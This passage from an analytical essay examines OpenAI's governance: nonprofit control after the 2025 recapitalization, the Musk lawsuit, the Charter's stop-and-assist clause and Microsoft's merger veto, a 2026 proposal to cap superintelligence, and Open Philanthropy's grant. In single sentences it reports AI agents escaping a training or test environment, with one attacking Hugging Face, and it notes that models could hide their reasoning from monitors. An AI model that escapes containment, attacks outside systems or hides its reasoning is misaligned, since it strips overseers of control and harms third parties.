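| Directors must serve the mission | Kept at the Foundation; at the corporation, the mission takes sole priority only on safety and security |
| Most directors are independent and hold no equity | The corporation's board must have an independent majority, as judged by that board |
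| Investors' and employees' profits have a cap | Dropped |
| The nonprofit governs any AGI | Dropped; Microsoft has access to OpenAI's technology until 2032 |

The Foundation's control of the corporation does not depend on its 26 percent of the shares. Gioino wrote that the nonprofit had ceded 74 percent control, but the power to choose directors comes from a special class of stock that only the Foundation holds. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) also requires the Foundation's approval for any change to the corporation's mission and any sale of the business. Under the memorandum, this control lasts only while the Foundation keeps the special stock, and the Foundation's own board decides whether to give up that stock.

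The condition most relevant to safety lets a committee of the Foundation's board require OpenAI to reduce a risk or stop the release of a model, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would not require either step. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the corporation's board but can observe all its meetings. These powers, if used, are stronger than anything in an ordinary mission statement. The terms also preserve the Charter as a published statement of principles.

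OpenAI must also report publicly each year on its progress toward the mission, and its senior staff must be available to meet the California attorney general's office every quarter. The Foundation must give 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control or of mission, and must pay for the experts the state hires to review the change.

### One year later

In October 2026, an advocacy site, OpenAI Report Card (2026), concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent." Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the corporation's board. The exceptions are Kolter and Christiano, whose appointment in September satisfied a condition of the memorandum about six weeks before the deadline.

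Parent organizations often put their own directors on a subsidiary's board as a simple way to control it, so overlapping boards are not in themselves a sign of wrongdoing. But these nine people have different duties in their two jobs. At the Foundation they must serve the mission, while at the corporation they must weigh it against stockholders' interests on everything except safety and security. If the Foundation ever considered giving up its special stock, most of the people deciding would also be directors of the company it would release from its control. The memorandum's remedy is annual training on the two sets of duties, which the corporation's compliance chief helps to provide.

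Some directors have private interests too. About two months after the memorandum, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo held equity. Altman has more than $2 billion in roughly nine companies that do business with OpenAI, including about $1.7 billion in Helion, a fusion energy company that has discussed selling power to OpenAI. He has no equity in OpenAI and has said that his salary is the minimum needed for health insurance (Fortune, 2024). His lack of equity is less reassuring because he can still profit from what OpenAI buys.

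The report card is not a neutral audit. It says that expecting OpenAI to put the mission first was "never realistic", and it treats Christiano's appointment as public relations, which is a guess about motive. A stake in a supplier doesn't prove that OpenAI overpaid. But the count of directors doesn't rely on guesswork, and it is enough to show that few of the people overseeing the corporation on the charity's behalf are independent of the corporation.

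The Foundation has become the largest charity in the United States by estimated assets. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes The New York Times, which obtained a tax filing that valued the Foundation's interest in OpenAI at about $167 billion at the end of 2025. The total comprised $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) also reported. The Foundation gave away about $41 million in 2025, up from around $7.6 million in 2024.

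That is about 0.025 percent of its year-end wealth, but the comparison is a little unfair because the Foundation began 2025 with only $14 million on hand and completed the recapitalization in late October. Its chair, Bret Taylor, has talked of $1 billion for 2026, according to Inside Philanthropy (2026). If the Foundation were legally a private foundation, it would generally have to pay out about 5 percent of its investment assets a year, or more than $8 billion. The rule doesn't apply because the Foundation still qualifies as a public charity, as Aprill explains in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?*

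Nearly all of the Foundation's money is in OpenAI stock, so even a director who sat only on the Foundation's board and cared only about its grants would have a reason to want the company's valuation to rise.

### Musk v. Altman

Musk's lawsuit gave a court the obvious chance to decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. He claimed that Altman and Brockman had broken a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves, and that Microsoft had helped. He wanted about $150 billion redirected to charity and the for-profit structure undone (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). OpenAI answered that it had never promised to remain a nonprofit forever, and that Musk had sued because he couldn't control it.

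After a three-week trial in Oakland, nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, so the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, could have disagreed with its finding. She adopted it the same day, May 18, 2026, and dismissed Musk's claims.

The time limit for suing over breach of a charitable trust was three years, and Musk had sued in August 2024. He argued that the breach was not complete, or at least not known to him, until Microsoft's investment in 2023. OpenAI pointed out that his direct donations had ended in 2017 and that it had created the for-profit company in 2019. According to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026), the jurors sided with OpenAI on this, the first item on their verdict form, and never reached the rest, including whether the founders' dealings with Musk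 had created a charitable trust and whether anyone had breached it.

OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, insisted that the decision was substantive, not technical. He has a point about Musk, because someone who knew what was happening and waited years to object has a weaker claim that OpenAI deceived him. But a charity's duty is to its beneficiaries, and a donor's delay in objecting is not evidence that the charity served them well.

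Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, said he planned to appeal. The judge thought there was substantial evidence for the jury's finding, and appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact. It is unclear whether Musk has filed an appeal, and no ruling on one had appeared by early December 2026.

### How much of a higher standard this supports

In a footnote, Not for Private Gain argues for holding OpenAI to its mission. It accepts that an ordinary company could, in principle, build AGI responsibly. But it objects that OpenAI committed itself to "a higher standard" in its articles of incorporation and public statements, repeatedly benefited from being a charity, and then tried to discard that structure under the pressure it was meant to withstand.

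OpenAI has a serious argument that it needed more money than donations could provide. GPT-3, its 2020 language model, needed more than 17,000 times the compute of the first GPT model, released two years earlier. By 2025 Google had committed $75 billion to AI, over 570 times everything OpenAI had raised in donations. A charity that refused outside capital would have kept its principles but lost any influence over how others built AGI. This is a good defense of creating the capped-profit company in 2019. It is also a partial defense of later removing the profit caps, since some investors had declined to invest under the old structure.

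The argument that the mission requires OpenAI to keep up with its competitors is a poor defense of the plan to remove the nonprofit's control. The nonprofit kept control, and OpenAI's valuation still reached $852 billion the following year. The argument also assumes that humanity is better off if OpenAI gets to AGI first. The best reason to believe this was that OpenAI, unlike Google, answered to a charity. Brockman said in 2019 that the true mission was for AGI to go well, not for OpenAI to be the one to build it.

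OpenAI also replies that the nonprofit is still in charge. This is legally correct, and critics who infer a loss of control from its 26 percent stake are mistaken. The practical record is less reassuring, because when the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman in 2023, he returned as chief executive five days later.

The third reply is that two regulators examined the restructuring and let it proceed. Their decision deserves weight because they had lawyers, financial advisers and access to documents that outside critics lacked. But by not objecting, they did not certify that OpenAI has been faithful to its mission. The California Attorney General relied "expressly and solely" on information OpenAI supplied, and waived no rights. That office is now investigating an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped a training environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

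This history supports heavier duties better than any other part of a higher standard. OpenAI has these duties because a charity controls it now, so they last as long as that control does and don't depend on anyone's disappointment about what it promised in 2015. More scrutiny is justified for a similar reason. Attorneys general need to examine a charity to supervise it, and OpenAI has agreed to that scrutiny.

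People also have reason to give less weight to OpenAI's assurances that its present governance structure will last. Altman told Congress in 2023 that "binding legal commitments" capped investors' profits, but the caps were gone in less than three years. That change is weak evidence about whether OpenAI reports its safety tests honestly.

More blame is harder to justify, because no court or regulator has found that OpenAI breached its charitable duty, and the duty is vague enough that honest directors could disagree about it. The best case for blame is the December 2024 plan, in which OpenAI tried to remove a safeguard it had advertised to recruits and to Congress. It changed course after two attorneys general intervened. Although a company that had never been a charity would have had no such safeguard to remove, OpenAI had attracted donations and staff by offering it.

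## The Charter's promise to stop competing and assist

The stop-and-assist clause is much more specific than OpenAI's charitable mission, and keeping it could mean giving up most of the company's business. OpenAI published the clause in April 2018, in the Charter's section on long-term safety, out of concern that the last stage of AGI development might become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions." OpenAI wrote that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, "we commit to stop competing with and start assisting this project." It would settle the details in "case-by-case agreements," but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years."

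This is a strange promise for a company to make, but it fit how OpenAI then described itself. In the Charter, OpenAI said it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others achieve beneficial AGI. But it also wrote that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities," and the better it does at that, the less likely anyone else is to get close to AGI first.

### Who decides, and what would count as a breach

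OpenAI named no outside judge, so it decides for itself whether each condition holds. Today the Foundation's board would presumably make that decision, and it would depend on the company's managers for most of the facts.

OpenAI set no minimum for "value-aligned" or "safety-conscious." "Value-aligned" leaves the most room for argument, because it could mean only that the other project wants AGI to benefit everyone, or that it agrees with OpenAI about who should control the technology. "Safety-conscious" is less demanding, since people can be conscious of a danger and still handle it badly.

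The words "before we do" are also ambiguous. They could mean that the other project must get close to AGI while OpenAI is still far from it, so OpenAI would be free of the clause once it got close itself. Or they could mean that the other project only has to be on course to finish first, so OpenAI would have to stop competing even if it were only narrowly behind. OpenAI's stated reason for the clause favors the second interpretation, because a race is not dangerous when one competitor is far behind.

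The numerical trigger is less precise than it looks, because "success" could mean building AGI or building it first. Under the first reading, a project with the same chance of building AGI each year passes if that chance is above about 29 percent, because 1 − 0.71² is roughly 0.5. Now suppose three evenly matched developers each have an independent 60 percent chance of building AGI within two years. All three pass under the first reading, but none passes under the second. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94 percent, and they share it equally, so each has only a 31 percent chance of being first. However near AGI is, no developer in an evenly matched race has a better-than-even chance of winning, so under the second reading the clause would never take effect in the kind of race OpenAI was worried about.

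OpenAI also called this trigger "typical," so it could act on weaker evidence or require stronger evidence. It didn't specify what it would have to stop doing. It could stop training larger models and still sell ChatGPT, which competes with other chatbots but doesn't necessarily bring AGI closer.

OpenAI's commitment to stop competing and assist doesn't seem to depend on first signing one of the "case-by-case agreements", though some readers think it does. The Charter leaves only the "specifics" to those agreements. OpenAI can't assist a project that refuses its help, but it can stop competing without anyone's consent, and it can at least open negotiations.

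OpenAI's promise leaves many terms open, but a conditional promise can still be serious. A fire insurer makes a serious promise even though it pays only if the house burns down. Unlike the insurer, though, OpenAI decides for itself whether the conditions have been met, so its promise has content only if it has to check for them and judge them honestly.

OpenAI would clearly breach the Charter's promise if it raised more money to catch up after its directors concluded that a laboratory they trust had a 70 percent chance of building AGI within two years, while OpenAI was at least three years away. Refusing to assess the other laboratory at all, for fear of what the assessment would find, would be a less visible breach. OpenAI can keep competing without breaching the promise as long as it honestly and reasonably believes that nobody is ahead.

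### Whether OpenAI could lawfully keep the promise

Competition law gives OpenAI another reason for caution. Hua and Belfield (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence & Antitrust*, examined the clause under Article 101(1), the EU's ban on agreements between companies that restrict competition. They thought EU law would probably apply to American AI companies because the market for AI is global.

A promise that OpenAI makes on its own falls outside the prohibition. The legal risk arises when competitors respond to each other's announcements, because regulators can treat a series of public statements as a common understanding. Hua and Belfield cite an investigation of container shipping lines in which the European Commission took the preliminary view that announcing future price increases broke the law, even without direct contact between the companies. Hua and Belfield advised OpenAI not to urge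 competitors to adopt similar clauses. Two developers that agreed to be bound by such a clause could break the law just by agreeing, even if its conditions were never met.

Assistance is legally riskier than the promise itself. Joint research between competitors is most likely to be illegal when each could have built the product alone, when they join forces shortly before launch, and when no strong competitor remains. OpenAI chose a trigger that is likely to create all three conditions. It would join the leader in the last two years of development, when few other companies could keep up.

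The companies could ask for an exemption on the ground that cooperation makes AI safer. Competition lawyers usually assume that racing gives customers better products, so the companies would have to prove that racing makes AI more dangerous. They would also have to show that enough competition remained. Hua and Belfield call this a catch-22, because the agreement is more likely to be lawful if more competitors keep racing, but it then does less good.

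None of this excuses OpenAI from stopping, though. Hua and Belfield distinguish assistance from steps a developer can take alone, such as moving its researchers to safety work, slowing its development of AGI or disbanding its AGI teams. These steps are lawful if they are unilateral, although even telling the leading developer about their timing could turn them into an agreement. OpenAI could therefore keep the painful half of its promise, which is to stop competing, without a lawyer's approval.

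*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, in September 2026 under the main American antitrust law. They allege that the companies agreed to slow AI down, citing the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman had said that OpenAI wouldn't wait for one.

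### The Microsoft veto

The most damaging story about the clause dates from 2019, a year after OpenAI published it, when the company was negotiating an investment from Microsoft. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz told it in an April 2026 New Yorker profile of Altman, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes at length in *OpenAI #16*.

According to their account, Amodei, then a senior researcher at OpenAI, gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands. The top demand was to preserve the clause, and Altman agreed to it. In June, as the deal was closing, Amodei found that it now included a provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from any merger. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," he recalled. He confronted Altman, who denied that the provision existed. Amodei read it aloud and then made another colleague confirm it to Altman directly. Altman told the magazine he doesn't remember this.

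Amodei is not a neutral witness, since he left in 2020 and now runs OpenAI's main competitor. But the important fact is the text of the contract, while Altman's reported answer is about the confrontation. Altman may have forgotten an unpleasant conversation from seven years earlier, but if a colleague had made the clause his first demand, it is harder to believe that Altman didn't know what the provision meant.

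Giving Microsoft the veto could wrong the people relying on OpenAI's promise even before the promise came due. No other project was close to AGI in 2019, so OpenAI had not yet had to stop competing with anyone. But suppose a man promises to drive his neighbor to the hospital if she ever falls ill at night, and then signs a contract that lets his brother forbid any trip. He hasn't failed to drive her anywhere, because she is still healthy, but she can no longer be sure of a ride. If he lets the promise stand without telling her, he has already wronged her, because she doesn't know to make other plans. Contract law similarly lets one side treat a contract as broken before performance is due if the other side has deliberately made itself unable to perform.

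The veto did not leave OpenAI completely unable to keep its promise. The promise doesn't contain the word "merge," although people often call it the "merge-and-assist clause." OpenAI could still have stopped training new models, moved staff to safety research or helped a leading project. Microsoft might also have agreed to a merger. Large investors commonly want a say before a company they have funded merges into another, so the veto may have had nothing to do with the Charter.

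Amodei's figure of eighty percent therefore overstates how much OpenAI could no longer do, but it makes more sense as a measure of what he thought the Charter was worth. A merger is the most convincing way to stop competing, because the staff, models and chips all move at once and nobody has a reason to start again. OpenAI gave an outside investor a veto over that option and kept the clause on its website without mentioning the veto.

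If the account is right, OpenAI had at least partly broken its duty to remain able to keep the clause, though not the clause itself. Altman had also given Amodei his word, so Amodei has a stronger complaint than the public.

### What remains of the clause in 2026

On April 26, 2026, Altman published five principles to guide OpenAI's work: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. The stop-and-assist clause is not among them, and he does not mention the Charter. In its June public policy agenda, OpenAI said that these principles "shape how we build AI."

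Even so, OpenAI has not clearly withdrawn the clause. The clause was still on the Charter page on June 24, 2026, and the page still introduced the Charter as the principles OpenAI uses to carry out its mission. There is no sign of a repeal since then. The copy of the Charter in AGORA, an independent archive of AI laws and policies, has the same wording. AGORA's summaries describe a promise to help safety-conscious projects that are nearing AGI, but leave out the condition that they get there before OpenAI. Many people probably remember the promise in this broader form.

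The October 2025 recapitalization preserved the clause, as some defenders say, because California's terms kept the Charter published with the clause in it. But publishing a promise does not by itself create a duty to act on it. The attorney general would have an obvious reason to question OpenAI if it deleted the Charter, but it is doubtful that anyone could take the company to court for leaving the Charter up and deciding year after year that no project qualified.

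The closest equivalent to the clause in the new principles is Altman's forecast that OpenAI will sometimes need to collaborate with competitors before going further. This improves on the clause in one respect, because OpenAI could act on it when several developers are level. But OpenAI would keep competing while it collaborated.

Altman has pledged to be open about changes to OpenAI's principles, so if the stop-and-assist clause no longer applies, OpenAI owes the public an explanation, which the principles do not give. If the clause still applies, OpenAI has to keep checking whether anyone has met its conditions.

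### Would Anthropic have triggered the clause in 2026?

Anthropic is the obvious candidate, partly because its chief executive is the man who fought hardest to keep the clause.

Anthropic has a strong claim to be value-aligned, because few people can have cared more about the Charter than Amodei did. Altman might disagree. In August 2026 he voiced concern about a few powerful companies dominating AI, and TechRadar's *The right approach is for people to deeply control the future* described this as a probable reference to Amodei. OpenAI could also argue in good faith that helping one company to win would break another of the Charter's promises, not to "unduly concentrate power."

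But this argument would disqualify every project, because whoever builds AGI first will have a great deal of power, and OpenAI would then have promised nothing. A better objection would have to show that Anthropic in particular would misuse the power. OpenAI is badly placed to judge that. Murgia (2026), in *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, blames the deep split between the two companies for a race toward ever more powerful models.

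OpenAI could hardly deny that Anthropic is safety-conscious. In September 2026 Amodei published an essay that warned of possible catastrophe and called on the industry to slow down, and Altman promptly supported it. Days later OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, revealed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, as Yildirim (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*. "Safety-conscious," the term OpenAI chose, is a low bar. Anthropic can meet it even if critics are right that it has weakened some of its own safety pledges, or that no company racing to build AGI is doing what safety requires.

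Whether Anthropic was close to AGI depends on a definition that nobody has made precise. One reason to think it was close is that Altman said in August that he expected OpenAI to have AGI internally by the end of the year. If he was right, a competitor of about the same strength must have been close too. Skeptics can reply that chief executives are often too optimistic, and that doing most economically valuable work better than people is much harder than writing excellent code. Still, it would be odd for OpenAI to tell the public that AGI is months away and then argue that Anthropic has less than an even chance of building it within two years.

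The Charter's condition that another project come close to AGI "before we do" is hard to apply. In April 2026 Anthropic looked as if it might be ahead. Its new model, Claude Mythos, had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, and Anthropic was working with the leading cybersecurity companies to fix them. By September OpenAI was citing the capabilities of its own new model, Astra, and early evidence that AI was speeding up research. When the apparent leader changes within months, a lead doesn't show that either company will reach AGI first. Anthropic's higher revenue doesn't show it either, because customers pay for useful products, which may not come from the laboratory closest to AGI.

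Altman's forecast also makes this condition harder to meet. If OpenAI expects to have AGI by December, a competitor would have to get there by November for OpenAI to consider it ahead. If OpenAI always believes it is about to build AGI first, the promise never requires it to stop competing.

OpenAI and Anthropic have struggled to reach even a much smaller agreement. They came close to a deal to stress-test each other's models, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI*. The deal reached the contract stage before it collapsed. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, attributes the collapse to a trap that no voluntary safety agreement can escape. That may be too pessimistic, but two companies that can't agree to test each other's models are unlikely to agree on which of them should stop competing.

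Anthropic therefore probably did not trigger the clause in 2026. It met the conditions on values and safety well enough, and arguably the one on closeness, but it was roughly level with OpenAI, not clearly ahead. Evidence that only the companies have, such as results from their unreleased models, could change this conclusion.

Critics can fairly reply that OpenAI has followed the letter of the clause but not its purpose. Farrow and Marantz come close to this view. They cite a June 2025 blog post in which Altman wrote that "the takeoff has started," and they suggest that, under the Charter, this was arguably the moment when OpenAI might stop competing. Strictly speaking, it wasn't, because OpenAI tied its promise to another project's progress, not to progress in general. But the reason OpenAI gave for the promise was the danger of a hurried race late in development, and by its own account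 that race is now under way.

### The November 2026 proposal

OpenAI has since offered a different answer to the same danger. On November 30, 2026, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. A developer would have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they wrote they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future by building it, and that every frontier developer should be willing to make the same commitment.

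As a common measure they suggested perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had put forward about a week earlier, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, at each step, gives a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. If *p*ᵢ is the probability it gave to the piece that actually came next, its perplexity over *N* pieces is

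exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ).

A model that gives every correct piece of text a probability of one-eighth has a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely options. Better models have lower perplexity. OpenAI calls it its "closest approximation of model IQ."

The proposal has an advantage over the clause because it works when competitors are about equally advanced. Every developer stops at the same point, so nobody has to decide who is ahead or whether a hated competitor is value-aligned. OpenAI says that in September, when an AI agent had broken out of a closed test environment, the company temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models, and that this unilateral pause came "at a real competitive cost."

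But Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that developers respected it, or what would happen to one that didn't. They said it should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Perplexity doesn't measure that, because two models could predict text equally well while one was much better at hiding its reasoning. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026) called the proposal a fancy way of "saying there are no limits." This is a little harsh for a document meant to open a discussion, but it fairly describes the limits OpenAI has accepted so far.

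The proposal also demands much less of OpenAI than the clause does. The clause would require OpenAI to let someone else win, even if no other company had made a similar promise, while the proposal would have every developer slow down together and let OpenAI keep its place. Because the proposal depends on an agreement among competitors, it is also more exposed to antitrust law than a promise OpenAI can keep alone. It could serve the clause's purpose very well if governments or developers filled in the missing parts. Until they do, it could add to the 2018 promise but not replace it.

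### What so conditional a promise can justify

The clause gives OpenAI a heavier duty than its competitors have, though in most years a modest one. OpenAI has to stay able to stop competing, assess honestly whether another project has met the conditions, and tell people if it no longer intends to be bound. It could do this without giving up any revenue. A yearly statement of which projects it had considered, and why none qualified, would show that it still took the promise seriously, but OpenAI does not appear to have published one.

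The Charter's promise gives little basis for blaming OpenAI more than Google or Meta merely because it is still racing. Its conditions probably haven't been met, and it doesn't commit OpenAI to stop in other situations. Critics who say that OpenAI broke the clause by competing with Anthropic are treating it as the broader promise that many people remember. The Microsoft veto is a better but narrower ground for blame. The account of it comes largely from Amodei, it concerns only one way of keeping the promise, and the people with the strongest complaint are those who, like him, asked OpenAI to preserve the clause.

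OpenAI's defenders can add that in 2018 nobody knew what the approach to AGI would look like. A more exact promise might have been worse, and the company at least made a promise. These are good reasons not to sneer at the vague wording, but they don't explain why OpenAI gave Microsoft a veto a year later, or why Altman left the clause out of the new principles without comment.

The clause is a stronger reason to give OpenAI less benefit of the doubt about promises to hold back in the future. OpenAI says that it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, but it was the only judge of an earlier promise of this type and reportedly let an investor block the most convincing way of keeping it. Outsiders therefore have good reason to ask for a fixed threshold and an outside judge before they give the new statement much weight. They should ask the same of any developer that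 makes such a promise, but OpenAI's record makes the request harder for it to refuse.

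## Open Philanthropy's grant and the trust it lent

Holden Karnofsky was the closest thing OpenAI had to an outside judge when it published the Charter. He had joined its board a year earlier as part of Open Philanthropy's grant. People who worried about AI risk could believe that someone who shared their concerns was watching the company from the inside. But that reassurance came mostly from Open Philanthropy, so it isn't obvious that OpenAI should be held responsible for it.

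### What Open Philanthropy wanted for its money

Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $10 million a year for three years and received no equity. Karnofsky and one other director were to jointly oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work. Karnofsky planned to visit the office about once a week and to argue for alignment research, analysis of future policy problems and high-quality basic research.

Open Philanthropy cared more about this access than about the research it would fund. It wrote that the case for the grant "hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership." It wanted to be close to one of the leading laboratories because it expected them to be essential to giving safety researchers a good place to work and making their field respectable. It also thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably influence the outcome far more than any organization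 that only studied the risks.

OpenAI first asked Open Philanthropy about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded by proposing this grant. The partnership therefore seems to have been the funder's idea.

Open Philanthropy and OpenAI were unusually close. Amodei and Christiano, the OpenAI researchers who also advised Open Philanthropy, lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed these ties. It also wrote that it had picked out OpenAI and DeepMind largely on the views of its technical advisers, two of whom worked at OpenAI. Anyone who trusted OpenAI because Open Philanthropy did was therefore relying in part on the judgment of OpenAI's own staff, although Open Philanthropy also consulted other laboratories and safety organizations.

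At the end of the three years, Open Philanthropy planned to ask whether OpenAI looked like a significant positive force for reducing risk, and whether Open Philanthropy's involvement was tangibly helping OpenAI become one. A yes to either question could be enough, so OpenAI could pass while still making the world more dangerous, as long as Karnofsky was improving OpenAI. Open Philanthropy does not appear to have renewed the grant or published its answers.

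### What Karnofsky did with the seat

There is little public evidence of Karnofsky's influence. Defenders of the grant say that he got OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance concerns. Some add that he brought about specific improvements, but that confidentiality agreements prevent anyone from describing them. This may well be true, but outsiders can't check it, and even people who attended board meetings would find it hard to say what the board would have done without him.

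The best-documented episode came in 2019, when OpenAI was creating its capped-profit company. In the New Yorker profile that Mowshowitz quotes, Farrow and Marantz report that Karnofsky thought the deal severely undervalued the nonprofit. "I can't do that in good faith," he said, and according to notes from the time he voted against it. A lawyer for the board then warned that his dissent "might be a flag to investigate further" whether the new structure was legitimate. The minutes recorded him as abstaining, apparently without his consent. OpenAI says several employees remember him abstaining, and it gave the magazine the minutes.

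The minutes can't settle this, because the accusation is that they are wrong. Notes written at the time are better evidence than employees' memories seven years later, though their value depends on who wrote them. Karnofsky is Amodei's brother-in-law, but Amodei was still working at OpenAI in 2019 and Anthropic didn't exist yet, so a wish to help a competitor doesn't explain the objection.

In both versions, the director who represented the safety-minded funder did not support the biggest change to OpenAI's governance during his time there. He objected because he thought the charity was getting too little for what it gave up, not because of safety. People who were reassured by his presence apparently could not have known about his objection until 2026.

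Karnofsky stayed on the board after the three-year grant ended and left in the fall of 2021. Loeber reports in *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board* that Karnofsky cited a potential conflict of interest because his wife, Daniela Amodei, was helping to start Anthropic. She and her brother had left OpenAI in 2020, so the conflict had existed for months.

Helen Toner took over the safety role. When OpenAI (2021) announced her appointment that September, Altman praised her "emphasis on safety." She had worked at Open Philanthropy, and Karnofsky invited her to replace him, according to doc.surf's *Helen Toner*. Open Philanthropy had also given $55 million to establish the Georgetown University research center where she was director of strategy.

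Loeber describes Toner's board seat as "bought-and-paid-for." A reader of the timeline objected that the agreement had run for only three years, so Karnofsky could recommend a successor but couldn't impose one. How much credit or blame the grant deserves for Altman's dismissal in November 2023 depends on who is right. Toner was one of the four directors on the six-person board who dismissed him, and if someone else had held her seat and sided with him, the board would have split evenly.

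### Whether the money sped OpenAI up

Open Philanthropy's grant of $10 million a year was nearly as much as OpenAI had spent in all of 2016. If the $130.5 million OpenAI raised in donations includes the grant, Open Philanthropy provided 23 percent of that total.

Defenders of the grant say it did little except postpone OpenAI's next fundraising. OpenAI already existed and had rich backers, so with less money it would have created its for-profit company before 2019, or its first donors would have given more. One defender, who reread messages from the time and discussed them with Karnofsky, even hoped that Open Philanthropy's involvement had slowed AI down.

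Critics reply that a laboratory at the edge of the field can't know which experiments will work, so more money means more attempts. Suppose each attempt costs $1 million and independently has a 1 percent chance of producing a model impressive enough to attract a billion-dollar investor. With $100 million, OpenAI's chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. The $30 million grant raises that to 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73 percent. But if OpenAI could have drawn on the full $1 billion its founders announced, it was almost certain to succeed anyway, and the grant added practically nothing to its chances.

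These odds are invented, and the urn is a poor model of investors, who often fund a laboratory because of a good story and some smaller successes. But delaying fundraising can do harm even if the money would have come eventually. By March 2019 OpenAI could show investors GPT and GPT-2, neither of which existed in 2017, so the delay may have helped it raise more money on better terms. The delay also kept investors out for longer, and nobody has shown which effect was larger.

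The people who went to work at OpenAI probably mattered more than the $30 million. One supporter of the grant guesses that employees motivated by AI safety brought advanced AI forward by six months to three years, but doesn't credit the grant with most of those hires. The supporter would happily accept a race that was 0.001 percent faster in return for an OpenAI that was 5 percent more focused on alignment. On a ten-year path to AGI, 0.001 percent is about 53 minutes. That would be a very good trade, but both percentages are hypothetical, and the supporter thinks the actual speedup was much larger.

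Karnofsky defended the grant in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He agreed that faster progress leaves less time to prepare, but said that OpenAI had set some important precedents and that it was "highly debatable" whether it had done more harm than good. He said much of the grant's purpose was to take part in OpenAI's early decisions. In 2021 Alexander Berger, then Open Philanthropy's co-chief executive, had raised the possibility that people worried about AI risk might have helped bring DeepMind and OpenAI into existence and so sped AI up. He attributed the idea to the physicist Michael Nielsen and didn't endorse it, but said he hadn't seen the effective altruism movement, to which many of those people belonged, grapple with it much.

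Open Philanthropy, which has distributed more than $4 billion, has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving. It explained in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that it chose the new name to signal its growing work with other donors. It does not appear to have published a review of the OpenAI grant, which was much larger than any it had previously made to reduce risks from AI.

### Endorsement as the real price

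Hoffman thought that OpenAI had not given up a board seat for the money, since $30 million was only 3 percent of the $1 billion its founders had announced. He argued that OpenAI must have been getting something else, and that the obvious candidate was Open Philanthropy's public support. If OpenAI had only wanted Karnofsky's advice, it could have invited him over for a talk.

Several readers disagreed. One pointed out that OpenAI already had famous founders and all the talent it wanted. Another couldn't think of anyone who had concluded from the grant that OpenAI was serious about safety. Hoffman answered that the danger was that people arriving a year later would see OpenAI among Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants, next to organizations that worked on nothing else, and assume everyone agreed it was good for safety.

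Another reader objected that the $1 billion had only been pledged. This was a good objection, because only about 13 percent of the money ever arrived. Open Philanthropy was therefore one of OpenAI's largest donors, and young organizations commonly give large backers a board seat, so the price of the seat wasn't suspiciously low. Hoffman's answer was that a grant large enough to matter would have helped OpenAI grow, which he considered bad for safety.

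Hoffman's inference from the price fails, but his worry about newcomers doesn't depend on it. People will naturally take a large grant from a safety program as a sign that the funder thinks the recipient makes the world safer. Open Philanthropy hoped a leading laboratory would make the unfashionable subject of AI risk more respectable, but the grant could easily have made the laboratory more respectable too.

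### Job listings as a second endorsement

80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers that do a lot of good, also sent people toward OpenAI by listing OpenAI vacancies on its job board. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* reproduces a complaint to 80,000 Hours staff about OpenAI and Anthropic positions listed under AI safety. Some looked like lobbying or engineering support, and applicants got no warning about past behavior by OpenAI that the complainant considered risky.

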